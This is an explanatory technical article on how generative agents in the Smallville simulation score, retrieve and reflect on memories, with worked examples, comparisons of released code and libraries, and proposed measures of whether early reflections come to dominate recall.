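# Reflection and Retrieval in the Memory Streams of Generative Agents

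## What a generative agent remembers and why it needs a memory stream

A generative agent is a program that uses a language model to play a character over a long stretch of simulated time. It keeps a written log of what happens to the character, retrieves a few entries whenever the character has to act, and periodically adds general conclusions drawn from earlier entries. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design and called the log the memory stream. An entry that records a directly perceived event is an observation, and an entry that records a general conclusion is a reflection.

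The memory stream stores observations and reflections together, and each retrieval returns only a few entries, so the two compete to be retrieved. Suppose an agent concludes on its first morning that a neighbour is unfriendly. A week later, the stream also holds observations of the neighbour being pleasant on six mornings, but retrieval may keep returning the old conclusion. Do an agent's conclusions come to dominate what it recalls, and if so, do its early interpretations of its goals and relationships become fixed?

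### Language models, prompts and embeddings

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. Nothing carries over from one prompt to the next, so a character can "remember" breakfast only if other software adds a description of it to the prompt.

The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and its size is limited. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a working memory. Park and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the standard version had a window of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a version with a window four times as large held around 20 pages. The standard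 window therefore held about five pages, which had to fit the instructions, the situation, the character's past and the answer.

So the software has to choose what goes in, and for that it needs a way to tell which entries bear on the matter at hand. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, 1,536 of them in one of OpenAI's models, such that related texts get lists that lie close together. Cosine similarity is a common measure of closeness. It treats the two lists as arrows *a* and *b* and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

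cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when their vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* explains that a program searches a collection by embedding the query, comparing that embedding with the embedding of every stored text, and returning the closest texts. If two students are discussing a chemistry test, entries about the teacher and the schoolwork should score high, and entries about breakfast should score low.

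### Smallville

Park and colleagues placed 25 agents in Smallville, a small town in the style of the computer game The Sims, with a café, a bar, a park, a school, shops and houses. They ran the town for only two full game days, partly because the run took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in model usage.

The researchers gave each agent a past by writing a one-paragraph description of the character, which the software split at the semicolons and entered into the memory stream as separate memories. The paragraph for John Lin, a pharmacy shopkeeper, yields ten of these seed memories. Several are plain facts: he lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and his son Eddy, who studies music theory. Others are already judgments about people: John loves his family very much, he and his colleague Tom Moreno are friends who like to discuss local politics, and he "thinks Sam Moore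 is a kind and nice man".

At that moment John has perceived nothing, so the statement that Sam is kind isn't based on any observation, and the simulation may never supply one. The entry looks like a reflection because it makes a general judgement about a person, but a human wrote it and it cites no evidence. Some of the agent's relationships therefore include an interpretation before the simulation starts.

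Park and colleagues describe the seeds as "initial starting points" and expect an agent's behaviour to evolve as experience fills the stream. This expectation is reasonable, but they did not test it directly. Over the two days, they measured how far two pieces of news spread, how many agents came to know of each other, and how many attended a party. They did not track whether John's opinion of Sam changed.

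### From perception to action and back

At each time step, the game server sends each agent information about the other agents and objects within its visual range, and the software stores the agent's perceptions as observations. Each stored memory has a description in ordinary language, the time it was created and the time it was last retrieved. Most observations are dull. For example, Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, has entries about setting out pastries and about an empty refrigerator.

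The software then asks the language model whether the character should continue with its current plan or react. In an example from Park and colleagues, John comes home early and sees Eddy taking a short walk at 4:56 p.m. The software queries John's memory stream twice, once for John's relationship with Eddy and once for what Eddy is doing. For each query, it ranks the memories by a score that combines recency, importance and relevance. It then condenses the retrieved memories into a few lines: Eddy is John's son, he has been working on a composition for a class, and he likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music. Based on this summary, the model proposes that John ask Eddy about the composition. The software rewrites John's plan from that minute onward and generates his opening remark. It treats John's approach as an event for Eddy, so it searches Eddy's memory stream in the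 same way before generating his reply.

The query about the relationship comes up whenever one agent considers reacting to another. Whatever entries answer it best get consulted a great deal.

The prompt in this example also contains the agent summary, a generated paragraph describing the character's goals and disposition. To write it, the software retrieves memories about the character's core characteristics, daily occupation and feelings about recent progress in life, summarises each group, and adds the character's name, age and traits. Many prompts include this paragraph, so the software stores it and regenerates it only at intervals.

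After the seed memories, the stream takes in plans and reflections as well as observations. Each plan has a place, a starting time and a duration. A day's plan starts as five to eight broad chunks, which the model breaks down into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The agent writes reflections roughly two or three times a game day. Plans and reflections come up for retrieval alongside observations, so the agent acts and draws conclusions based partly on text that the model wrote earlier.

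Verbs such as "decide" and "think" are shorthand for these mechanisms. Park and colleagues liken their agents to animated Disney characters and state that the agents' behaviour does not imply genuine agency.

### Why retrieve at all?

A simpler design would keep one running summary of the character's life and paste it into every prompt. Park and colleagues argue against this with an example in which Isabella, who works in a café, is asked what she is passionate about these days. With a summary of all her experiences in the prompt, she gave a bland answer about collaborating on events and projects and keeping a café clean and organised. With retrieved memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and included, and about planning events such as the Valentine's Day party. This is only one example, but the result is plausible because most of a café worker's log is about café work,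 so a summary of everything in it will be too.

A drawback of retrieval is that a memory left out of the prompt can't affect the agent's response. In an interview, the agent Rajiv Patel answered that he had not been following the local election closely, although he had heard about Sam Moore's candidacy. For another agent, Tom, the software retrieved his plan to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but not his memory of hearing about the party, so he was unsure whether it was happening even though he knew what he planned to do there.

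Feng, Feng and Qin (2023), in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, argue that retrieval is a kind of summarisation because it also extracts the essential part of a large collection. The comparison is reasonable, since both methods leave out most of the stream. But retrieval makes a new selection for each query and leaves the original entries intact, while a written summary fixes the selection when it is written. Reflections share features of both. A reflection is a short summary of the entries available when it was written, but once it is in the stream, it is retrieved like any other record.

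*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) gives four reasons why agents still need a memory system now that context windows have grown to one or two million tokens. Models tend to lose information in the middle of a long context. Re-reading the entire history at every turn is slow and expensive. Systems that recall facts almost perfectly in a conversational test can fall to 40–60% when they have to use the same facts inside a task. Finally, memory has to change when the facts do. If a user lived in Berlin some months ago and has since moved to Lisbon, something has to determine what becomes of the old entry, and a larger window only gives the model access to both cities.

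### Believable characters, and then working agents

Park and colleagues designed the architecture to make characters believable, so they tested how believable the agents were. They interviewed agents at the end of the two days and asked 100 people to rank answers from five sources: the full architecture, three versions with parts of the memory switched off, and human crowdworkers writing in character. On TrueSkill, a rating system devised for ranking game players, the full architecture scored 29.89 and the version without access to reflections scored 26.88. The version with no access to the memory stream came last at 21.21. All the versions drew on memories that the full architecture had accumulated, so the gap of about three points shows how much reflections helped agents answer interview questions, not how a town of agents that never reflected would have turned out.

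We also learn little from it about whether the reflections were correct. A character who starts to dislike a neighbour on Monday and keeps doing so all week, regardless of how the neighbour behaves, may seem entirely human to an audience. In a game, that is harmless and may even help.

The design spread beyond games. Sheverev and colleagues report that most retrieval-based agent memories still use the Smallville scoring scheme. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) lists generative agents among the forerunners of systems that learn from their own past attempts at tasks, and describes a memory that retrieves by importance and relevance but not recency. The agent in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) takes notes during a task, then consolidates them into a lasting memory file like those coding agents keep. For agents like these, a wrong conclusion has consequences outside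 a story. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls "self-reinforcing error" the central risk of reflective memory, and warns that one incorrect reflection in a long-running agent could influence thousands of later decisions. Measurements are needed to establish how often this happens.

### Dominance and entrenchment

The worry about early conclusions conflates a claim about what the agent retrieves with a claim about what it then does. It helps to measure retrieval and behavior separately.

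Dominance means that reflections take a larger share of the retrieved memories than their share of the stream. Let the stream hold *N* memories, *R* of them reflections, and let a query return *k* memories, *r* of them reflections. Then

*D* = (*r* / *k*) / (*R* / *N*)

and reflections dominate when *D* is greater than 1. Take an invented stream of 1,000 memories with 50 reflections, and a query that returns 20 memories of which 5 are reflections. Reflections make up 5% of the stream and 25% of what reaches the prompt, so *D* is 5. The figure depends heavily on the queries, since a question about someone's character will attract more general statements than a question about lunch. A fair measurement would fix a set of queries in advance and average over them. Seed memories and plans belong in *N* but not in *R*.

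A high *D* does not prove a fault, because reflections are meant to stand in for many observations. Writing them would serve little purpose if they were never retrieved.

Entrenchment, the more serious problem, occurs when an early interpretation continues to guide behaviour after contrary observations have entered the stream. Behaviour that is merely consistent with an early interpretation doesn't show entrenchment. For example, when a user posing as a reporter asks John about the election, he answers that he and his friends have agreed to vote for Sam because they like his platform. This fits John's seeded opinion of Sam, but the example includes no bad behaviour by Sam that might have changed that opinion.

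One could measure entrenchment by asking an agent the same questions with two copies of its memory stream. Both copies would contain the observations that contradict an early interpretation, but only one would contain the interpretation itself. The other would also omit every later reflection, plan and summary that drew on the interpretation, since these would still carry its influence. The difference in how often the answers follow the interpretation is the amount of entrenchment. Repeating the test as contrary observations accumulate would show whether the difference fades.

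In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) developed much of the necessary method for a different purpose, to study whether accumulated memory makes assistants less safe. They freeze the memory at successive points, give each frozen copy the same test inputs without saving the results, and compare the answers with those of the same model without memory. This comparison helps separate the effects of memory from those of changing inputs. When they ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an American company then approaching collapse, unsafe replies increased over time both with and without memory, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive. Similarly, a character in Smallville could keep disliking a neighbour because the neighbour keeps being rude rather than because of accumulated memory.

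Dominance and entrenchment can each occur without the other. Reflections might fill most of a prompt and still be up to date, in which case they are dominant but not entrenched. Or a single stale reflection among twenty retrieved memories might determine the answer because it is the only one that directly addresses the question.

In Smallville, however, Isabella's stated interests drifted toward those of the agents around her within two days. Other agents kept bringing her ideas for her party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, that did not match the interests she had been given. She rarely refused. By the end, when an interviewer asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause was instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests and tends to make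 it agreeable.

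## How memories are scored and retrieved

Instruction tuning may explain why Isabella went along with the other agents' ideas, but those ideas could affect her later answers only if retrieval put them, or text based on them, into the prompt. Retrieval starts with a query, a piece of text that describes what the agent needs to know. The query can be an interviewer's question or one that the software generates, such as how John is related to Eddy. The software scores every memory in the stream for recency, importance and relevance. It rescales each score to the range from 0 to 1, adds the three, and copies the highest-ranked memories into the prompt until the prompt is full.

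### Recency, importance and relevance

Recency falls by half a percent for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. After *h* hours it is

recency = 0.995^*h*

A memory's recency is 1 just after the software retrieves it, 0.887 after 24 hours, 0.786 after 48 hours, and 0.5 after almost six days. Park and colleagues wanted events from a moment ago or from the same morning to stay in the agent's "attentional sphere". But every retrieval resets recency to 1, so an old memory that has just come up in conversation scores as high on recency as an event that has just happened.

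The language model assigns each memory an importance score. The software prompts it to "rate the likely poignancy of the following piece of memory" on a scale from 1, for purely mundane things like brushing teeth or making the bed, to 10, for extremely poignant ones like a break-up or a college acceptance. Park and colleagues report that the model gave a 2 to tidying a room and an 8 to inviting a crush on a date.

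Poignancy is a rather narrow kind of importance. John ought to remember that the pharmacy has run out of a common medicine, even though that isn't especially poignant. The prompt also contains only the memory itself, without describing the character or the situation. A grocery trip therefore gets the same rating whether the agent is buying milk or shopping for a party it has spent the week planning, unless the memory mentions the party.

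The software requests the rating once, when it creates the memory. *MEMOIR* (2026), a paper on memory for long-running agents, notes that this leaves the importance term static. Suppose Isabella sees a stranger order a coffee, and the stranger later turns out to be running against Sam for mayor. The memory of the coffee order keeps its low rating, although it has become more important.

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the query. The other two scores, recency and importance, don't depend on the query, so a memory that is both recent and important has an advantage for every query. This is one way the rule can favour reflections.

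### What normalisation does

The raw scores can't simply be added up, because importance runs from 1 to 10 while recency never exceeds 1. A difference of a single importance point would outweigh the whole range of recency. Park and colleagues therefore rescale each component by min-max normalisation:

*x*′ = (*x* − min) / (max − min)

Here *x* is a memory's raw score on one component, and min and max are the lowest and highest raw scores on that component in the stream. The lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The retrieval score is then a weighted sum of the normalised values:

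score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

In the paper, Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so scores run from 0 to 3.

Normalisation changes recency a great deal. Take a stream in which the most recently retrieved memory has a raw recency of 1 and the most neglected one has gone 48 hours without retrieval, for a raw recency of 0.786. A memory last retrieved 24 hours ago has a raw recency of 0.887, which becomes

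(0.887 − 0.786) / (1 − 0.786) ≈ 0.47

The 48-hour-old memory's score becomes 0. The raw difference of about 0.21 between the most and least recent memories becomes 1, as large as the difference between the least and most important events in the agent's life.

Over two days, the decay factor hardly matters, because normalisation stretches the recency values over the same range whatever the factor. With a factor of 0.99, which doubles the hourly loss, the 24-hour-old memory would get 0.44 instead of 0.47. How long the most neglected memory has gone without retrieval matters much more. If it has gone a week, its raw recency is about 0.43, and the 24-hour-old memory gets 0.80 after normalisation. Recency therefore separates yesterday's memories from today's most sharply when the stream is short, as it was in Smallville, which ran for only two days.

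The other components work the same way. If an agent's life is uneventful and no memory rates above 4, a memory rated 4 gets the full point for importance. The memory that best matches the query always gets the full point for relevance, even if the agent has never encountered anything related to the query and the match is poor.

### Rajiv, Tom and the missing memories

Park and colleagues found that the agents' most common errors included failing to retrieve relevant memories, inventing embellishments, and speaking too formally. Their two examples of failed retrieval were Rajiv's answer about the election and Tom's doubt about a party he had already made a plan for.

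Tom's case is the clearer of the two because his doubt conflicts with what his memory stream contained. Rajiv's answer doesn't strictly contradict his stream, since a person can know who is running for mayor and still not follow the election closely.

A failure like Tom's can happen because the formula scores each memory separately. His plan makes sense only together with the news that Isabella is holding a party, but the formula doesn't link the two. The table below gives a worked example, using an invented version of his stream with five memories and a question about the party.

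| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance rating | Cosine similarity | Recency + importance + relevance, normalised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to discuss the election with Isabella at her party | 2 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.80 | 2.25 |
| Chat with Isabella at the café | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.98 + 0.25 + 0.50 | 1.73 |
| Hearing that Isabella is holding a party | 30 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.35 + 0.25 + 1.00 | 1.60 |
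| Quarrel with his wife | 48 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Stocking shelves | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for two memories, it includes the plan and the chat. The news of the party matches the question best, but it ranks third because the software last retrieved it 30 hours ago.

Adding a sixth memory can change which of the other five are retrieved, even if the sixth is not. In this example, the sixth is a dull errand, unrelated to the party, that the software last retrieved a week ago. It has the lowest value on every component, so it scores 0 and is not retrieved. But it widens the range of the recency scale, which raises the recency score for the news of the party from 0.35 to 0.75. The news now totals 2.00 and ranks second, so it reaches the prompt and Tom knows about the party.

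Each retrieval also affects the next one, because the software measures a memory's recency from the last time it retrieved that memory. The plan and the chat become recent again, while the news of the party keeps getting older. In a two-day stream, a memory that the software hasn't retrieved since the start moves from 0 to 1 on recency when it is first retrieved. That gain is as large as a rise from the lowest importance in the stream to the highest.

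The language model can't detect that a memory is missing. It writes a fluent answer from the few entries it receives, so when retrieval misses a relevant memory, the agent says that it doesn't know or isn't sure. Missed memories also can't correct early conclusions. For example, an agent may continue to treat a neighbour as unfriendly because its observations of the neighbour being pleasant on six mornings fall just below the retrieval cutoff.

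### The paper and the released code

The code that Park and colleagues released with their paper weights recency, relevance and importance unequally. Each agent is stored with a weight of 1 for all three, but retrieve.py multiplies these weights by 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. Relevance therefore counts six times as much as recency. Sheverev and colleagues report that all three weights are 1 in the code, but this is true only of the stored weights.

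Mesa-LLM is a library for simulations with language-model agents. According to a comment in its *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, the normalising function mirrors the one in the Smallville retrieval code. If every memory has the same raw score, max − min is zero and the division is impossible, so the function gives every memory the midpoint, 0.5. This could happen to recency at the very start of a simulation, when an agent's seed memories have all just entered the stream. Recency would then have no effect on their ranking.

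The rest of Mesa-LLM's memory differs from the paper, as its developers acknowledge. It computes recency from the number of simulation steps since a memory was created, so retrieving a memory does not refresh it. It has no relevance score yet, so the ranking is the same whatever the agent needs to know. The language model rates importance from 1 to 5 by how much an event helps with a task, and the prompt includes up to five earlier memories for context. This measure differs from the paper's poignancy rating, though it probably suits an agent performing tasks better.

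Park's teaching material stays closer to the paper. Stanford University's *Assignment 1*, from his 2024 course on simulations, has students compute recency from the last access time, look up a stored importance score, and calculate relevance by cosine similarity. The accompanying lecture, *Architecting Generative Agents* (Park, 2024), gives the same weighted sum but leaves the weights as symbols.

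The lecture also shows a sample of Isabella's memory stream in which "Giorgio is playing the piano" appears three times with the same timestamp. The three identical entries match any query equally well, so they are likely to rank next to each other and take up three places in the prompt. Repeated perceptions could therefore crowd out other memories even if none of them is especially important.

### LangChain

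LangChain, a widely used open-source library for building applications on language models, includes its own version of the generative agent's memory. It uses almost the same importance prompt as Park and colleagues but combines the scores differently. LangChain's *Time-Weighted Retriever* adds the similarity between memory and query to a recency term:

score = (1 − decay rate)^*h* + similarity

As in Smallville, *h* is the number of hours since the last access. LangChain sets the decay rate to 0.01 by default, so recency falls by 1% an hour, twice as fast as in the paper. The retriever returns four memories by default. It includes importance in the score only if the developer adds it to the list of extra terms, which is empty by default.

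Even when a developer includes importance, it counts for little. LangChain's *GenerativeAgentMemory* divides the rating by 10 and multiplies it by a weight, which is 0.15 by default. The most poignant event should therefore add 0.15 to the score, and the most mundane 0.015. A memory's score drops by that difference, 0.135, in about 14 hours without retrieval. A comment in the code shows that the developers wanted importance to count for less than similarity and time.

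An older version of the code also mistakenly reads only the first character of the model's rating, so it treats a 10 as a 1. A break-up rated 10 (extremely poignant) then gets the same importance as brushing teeth, while an event rated 9 gets nine times as much. Anyone who used this version to study which memories dominate an agent's recall would find the most important ones missing.

LangChain's formula also doesn't normalise anything. If the similarities in Tom's example are plain cosines, they run only from 0.70 to 0.90, so the best match gains just 0.20 over the worst, while recency varies by about 0.38 over 48 hours. With importance included, the plan still comes first and the chat second, but stocking shelves now comes third with 1.72 and the news of the party fourth with 1.68, even though the agent was asked about a party. The news would still be retrieved here, because the default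 limit is four memories. In a stream of hundreds, it could easily rank twentieth and be left out.

### Other ways to score a memory

Some later systems change what counts as a match. *GATSim* (2025) uses generative agents to simulate how people travel around a city, and scores memories by keyword, by meaning and by place and time. Each kind of matching has its own weight, and the system adds terms for recency and importance:

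scoreᵣ(*m*) = *w*ᵣ · matchingᵣ(*m*) + δ · recency(*m*) + γ · importance(*m*)

The subscript *r* stands for the kind of matching, and *m* for the memory. Matching by meaning uses embeddings, as in Smallville. To match sets of items such as keywords, *GATSim* uses the overlap coefficient, which is the number of items the two sets share divided by the size of the smaller set. A memory tagged only "bridge" is a perfect match for a query tagged "bridge, morning, traffic", because the query includes the memory's only tag.

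Place and time make sense as separate criteria for a traveller, because a memory of being stuck on a bridge at eight in the morning is relevant to tomorrow's commute over that bridge even if the two descriptions share few words. *GATSim* uses a decay factor of 0.90 or 0.95 per day, which is similar to Smallville's 0.995 per hour, or about 0.89 per day.

Some systems also take the type of memory into account when scoring. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025), which describes a conversational agent modelled on a particular person, keeps the normalised sum with all weights at 1 but lets the developer add points for chosen keywords or memory types. It also keeps facts about the person in a separate stream and retrieves 10 memories from that stream and 25 from the ordinary one, so memories from one don't displace those from the other. UXAgent, which simulates people trying out a website, gives each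 type of memory its own weight and uses different weights in its fast and slow modules. Scoring by type could raise or lower the scores of reflections relative to those of observations.

An exercise in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds a fourth term for emotional valence, meaning how positive or negative a memory is. It scores the strength of the emotion from 0 to 1 and multiplies the score by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. A very unpleasant memory can therefore gain up to 1.5 points from valence, more than recency, importance or relevance could each add. An agent with this rule would recall one insult from a neighbour far more readily than a week of small kindnesses. The exercise presents this as a deliberate negativity bias for students to compare with the standard rule. The ordinary importance prompt may have a milder negativity bias, since a language model is likely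 to rate a quarrel as more poignant than a friendly nod.

### Do the weights matter?

*Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of memory in coding agents, uses the same weights as the released Smallville code: 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. It describes its scoring rule as an adaptation of Smallville's, not a replication. Each component is normalised, and recency decays by a factor of 0.99 per step of the task. For importance, the language model rates how relevant an item will be to later software work instead of how poignant it is.

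These weights, applied to the normalised values in Tom's table, rank the news of the party second with 3.67, close behind the plan at 3.88. The chat at the café drops to fourth. A designer could therefore prevent Tom's mistake by giving relevance more weight, at least with these invented numbers. But importance and recency would then have less influence when they matter, for example when an urgent event has little to do with the wording of the query.

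The study also compared the adapted scoring rule with simpler ways of choosing what a coding agent keeps in its prompt, such as keeping the newest items. On the eight tasks where every method ran to completion, agents repeated an average of 0.75 tool calls per task with the scoring rule and 1.125 with the newest-first method, a difference well within the range of chance. Agents that kept their whole history in the prompt repeated no calls.

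This is weak evidence about the rule. Each method ran only once per task, a repeated call can be sensible after an edit, and the researchers had no valid measure of whether the agents had fixed the software. Coding tasks of at most 25 steps also differ greatly from several days of social life. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the three-part score is clearly better than keeping whatever is newest. Over the eight tasks, scoring also required 285 extra requests to the language model for importance ratings, in addition to the 198 steps of work.

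The researchers ran into a problem with recency that applies to any agent with a memory stream. An earlier version of their system updated an item's last-access time whenever it automatically included the item in a prompt, even if the agent had no use for it, so the last-access time no longer showed which items the agent needed. For the later comparison, they updated this time only when the software admitted an item to the working memory.

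Smallville's rule counts a retrieval as an access, so a memory's recency score is restored whenever it reaches the prompt, even if it contributes nothing to the answer. *MEMOIR* addresses a related weakness in the importance score by replacing the fixed rating with a running value that the software updates as the agent uses its memories. It also describes an earlier method, RMM, in which a language model marks whether the response cited each retrieved memory. Those marks train a small model that reorders later results. Both methods try to distinguish useful memories from those that are only retrieved often, which the original formula can't do.

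## How reflections are written from memories

The software uses the retrieval score to choose memories for writing reflections as well as for answering questions. A memory that scores below the cutoff can therefore be missing from the agent's reflections too, and those reflections stay in the stream.

Park and colleagues added reflections because agents that had only observations generalised poorly. In their example, a user asks Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, which of the people he knows he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations, Klaus picks Wolfgang Schulz, his college dormitory neighbour, because he has encountered Wolfgang most often, even though the two only ever see each other in passing. With reflections, Klaus picks Maria Lopez. By then his stream contains the conclusions that he is passionate about research and that Maria puts effort into her own research,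 in a different field, so the model can infer that they share an interest.

A language model could in principle work this out from raw observations when the question comes up, but many hours of observations of Klaus in the library and Maria at her books wouldn't fit in one prompt. A reflection records the conclusion in a single line that fits in any later prompt.

### From a hundred records to five insights

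The software adds up the importance ratings of the latest events an agent has perceived and starts a round of reflection when the sum exceeds 150. This happened two or three times per game day. It takes about 75 events rated 2, the rating for tidying a room, or 19 events rated 8 to reach the threshold. An agent therefore draws its conclusions sooner, and from fewer events, when those events have higher ratings.

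The software first gives the language model the 100 most recent records in the stream and asks for the "3 most salient high-level questions we can answer about the subjects". Klaus's records include a conversation with a librarian about his project and an unoccupied desk at the library. The resulting questions include what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is.

The software then uses each question as a query and retrieves memories in the usual way, including earlier reflections. Park adds in his lecture that the retrieved memories can also include plans. The software lists them as numbered statements about Klaus and asks the model, "What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?" The prompt also requires each insight to end with the numbers of the statements behind it. One insight is that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification,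 "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The software stores this sentence in the stream as a reflection, with pointers to the four memories.

Feng and colleagues describe this as two kinds of summarising, in which the model condenses 100 records into three questions and later writes a summary with citations. The questions limit what the summary can cover. If none of them is about the neighbour, the model is unlikely to write a reflection about her in that round, whatever she did that day.

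The wording of the two requests probably also affects the reflections. The first request is for questions that the records can already answer, so the model has little reason to propose an open one, such as whether a neighbour is unfriendly or was only having a bad morning. The second is for five insights, regardless of how many the statements support.

LangChain's experimental version follows the same outline but doesn't store pointers from insights to the memories they came from. A comment in the code lists adding them as a task still to do. The code saves insights like any other memory, so a developer who later finds a false one can't look up its sources.

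### How many reflections a day?

Park and colleagues don't state whether the model writes five insights per question or per round. If it writes five for each of the three questions, a round yields 15 reflections, and a day with two or three rounds yields 30 to 45. If it writes five per round, the same day yields 10 to 15. LangChain's code matches the first reading because it generates insights separately for each topic. Both estimates assume that the model always supplies all five insights and that the software stores every one, including repeats of earlier reflections.

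The number of reflections per round matters for dominance because it sets their share of the stream. If the average event has an importance of 2, the stream gains about 75 observations between rounds. Leaving plans aside, one new entry in six is then a reflection if each round produces 15, and one in 16 if it produces five. Three reflections in a prompt of 20 memories would therefore count as dominance at five per round but not at 15.

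### Reflection trees

One of the numbered statements in Klaus's prompt, that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, is a reflection from an earlier round, although it looks like an observation. If the model cites it in support of a new insight, the new reflection is based partly on the old one. Over several rounds, this produces what Park and colleagues call a tree of reflections.

The leaves of Klaus's tree are observations, such as Klaus writing his paper. The reflections above them stay close to particular activities, like his enjoyment of the book, and the next ones up are more abstract, like his dedication to research on gentrification. The conclusion at the top is that he is highly dedicated to his research.

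The pointers form a network in which every link leads back to an earlier memory. This network need not be a tree, in which each item has only one parent, because two reflections can cite the same observation and a third can then cite both reflections. A single observation can therefore support a later conclusion by several routes, and the conclusion will look better supported than it is.

### What reflections added in the interviews

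After the two-day run, Park and colleagues asked the agents 25 interview questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to unexpected events, and reflections. Each of the 100 evaluators watched a replay of one agent's life and could read its entire memory stream. The evaluator then saw one random question from each category and ranked the five sources' answers by believability.

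| Source of the answers | What the source could draw on | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| No reflection | Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | Observations | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | A replay of the agent's life and its memory stream | 22.95 |
| No memory | Nothing from the stream | 21.21 |

Removing reflections lowered the score by 3.01 points, also removing plans lowered it by another 1.24, and removing observations as well lowered it by another 4.43. Every difference between two sources was statistically significant (p < 0.001) except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory.

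Sources with equal TrueSkill ratings should each win half of their comparisons, and under the default settings a 3-point lead corresponds to winning about 69%. Reflections clearly helped, but an evaluator would still have preferred the answer written without them about three times in ten. Park and colleagues also report that the full architecture was eight standard deviations ahead of the version with no memory. This gap is less dramatic than it sounds, because TrueSkill's standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

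Maria's answers about a birthday present illustrate what the evaluators liked. When the interviewer asked what she might get Wolfgang, the version of Maria without reflections said she didn't know what he liked, although the two had interacted many times. With reflections, she answered confidently that he was interested in mathematical music composition and suggested books on the subject or special software.

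The human baseline was modest, with one crowdworker per agent watching the replay, looking through the memory stream and writing answers in character. Four of the 25 sets were so poor that other workers had to redo them. *LLMs Get a Life*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, asks whether the agents had surpassed humans at acting human or whether the result reflects a limitation of the evaluation method. The latter seems more likely, and Park and colleagues never meant the workers to represent the best that people can do.

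### Why the interviews can't detect entrenchment

A believable answer can still be wrong. Isabella knew about Sam's candidacy for mayor, but when the interviewer asked about it, she added that he was going to make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. The detail is believable because candidates often make announcements. The evaluators could see the memory stream and could have caught errors like this, but their task was to rank believability. Maria's confident answer is limited as evidence because it could also be wrong. Park and colleagues don't report whether Wolfgang had ever expressed an interest in mathematical music.

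Klaus's account of Wolfgang is even harder to assess. In the worked example, the two only pass each other in the dormitory. In a sample interview in Park and colleagues' appendix, Klaus says Wolfgang has been helping him with his research paper, over several conversations and with some great resources. When asked whom he would like to spend time with, he names a fellow student, Ayesha Khan, rather than Wolfgang or Maria. The passages may come from different runs of the simulation. Both portraits of Wolfgang are believable, and readers couldn't determine which was true by ranking their believability.

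The run also lasted only two days, enough for four to six rounds of reflection. That leaves little time for an agent to form an interpretation, encounter repeated evidence against it and then either change its behaviour or not. None of the published questions is about a conclusion that later events had contradicted. Park and colleagues call for observation over a longer period.

All four versions of the agent also used memories from the full architecture's run, so switching off access to reflections hides the reflections but not the later memories they influenced. Suppose Klaus concludes on the first evening that he has a lot in common with Maria, and so plans to have lunch with her the next day. The version without reflections can still access the plan and the observations from the lunch, so it can still be affected if the conclusion was a mistake.

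Park and colleagues had a good reason for this choice: separate runs would have diverged, and the interviews would then have compared agents with different lives. They also note that the true differences in believability may be larger than the ones they measured. But the choice left the experiment without a copy of the agent that was free of interpretations, which a test for entrenchment needs.

### Reflections as evidence for reflections

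An early reflection can affect the first step of the next round, because it may be among the 100 records from which the model generates its questions. If about 75 observations arrive between rounds, as estimated above, all 15 reflections from one round are still among the latest 100 records when the next begins, unless many plans have also been added. If one of those reflections concludes that the neighbour is unfriendly, the model may well generate a question about why Klaus and the neighbour don't get on. In a less eventful life, with an average importance of 1.25, about 120 observations would arrive between rounds and push the old reflections out of the 100, though retrieval could still bring them back at the next step.

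Earlier reflections can serve as evidence for new ones. The example prompt puts every statement in the same form, so nothing marks Klaus's enjoyment of the book as an earlier conclusion by the model. Plans can also serve as evidence, though they record only intentions. The model can cite an entry that schedules three hours of work on the research paper to support the conclusion that Klaus is dedicated, even if he spent the time talking to a friend.

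Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey of agent memory, *From Storage to Experience*, treat the separation of a reflection from its source as an advantage, because a stored reflection is an independent entry, free of the noise in the original record. This is a fair description of a correct reflection, but if the reflection is mistaken, the noise may include details that would expose the mistake, such as the fact that the neighbour was carrying a crying child when she failed to say hello.

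Memories can also share a source without an earlier reflection. In Park's lecture, a question about what excites Isabella retrieves three memories: she is planning a Valentine's Day party, ordering decorations for it and researching ideas for it. The same slide has a reflection, "I enjoy organizing events and making people feel welcome". All three memories follow from one intention to hold a party, which the researchers gave Isabella at the start, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence for the reflection.

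The procedure that Park and colleagues describe does not check whether the cited memories are independent of one another, or even whether they support the insight. A program could check for independence by following the pointers down to the observations and counting the distinct ones, but the software as described only stores the pointers.

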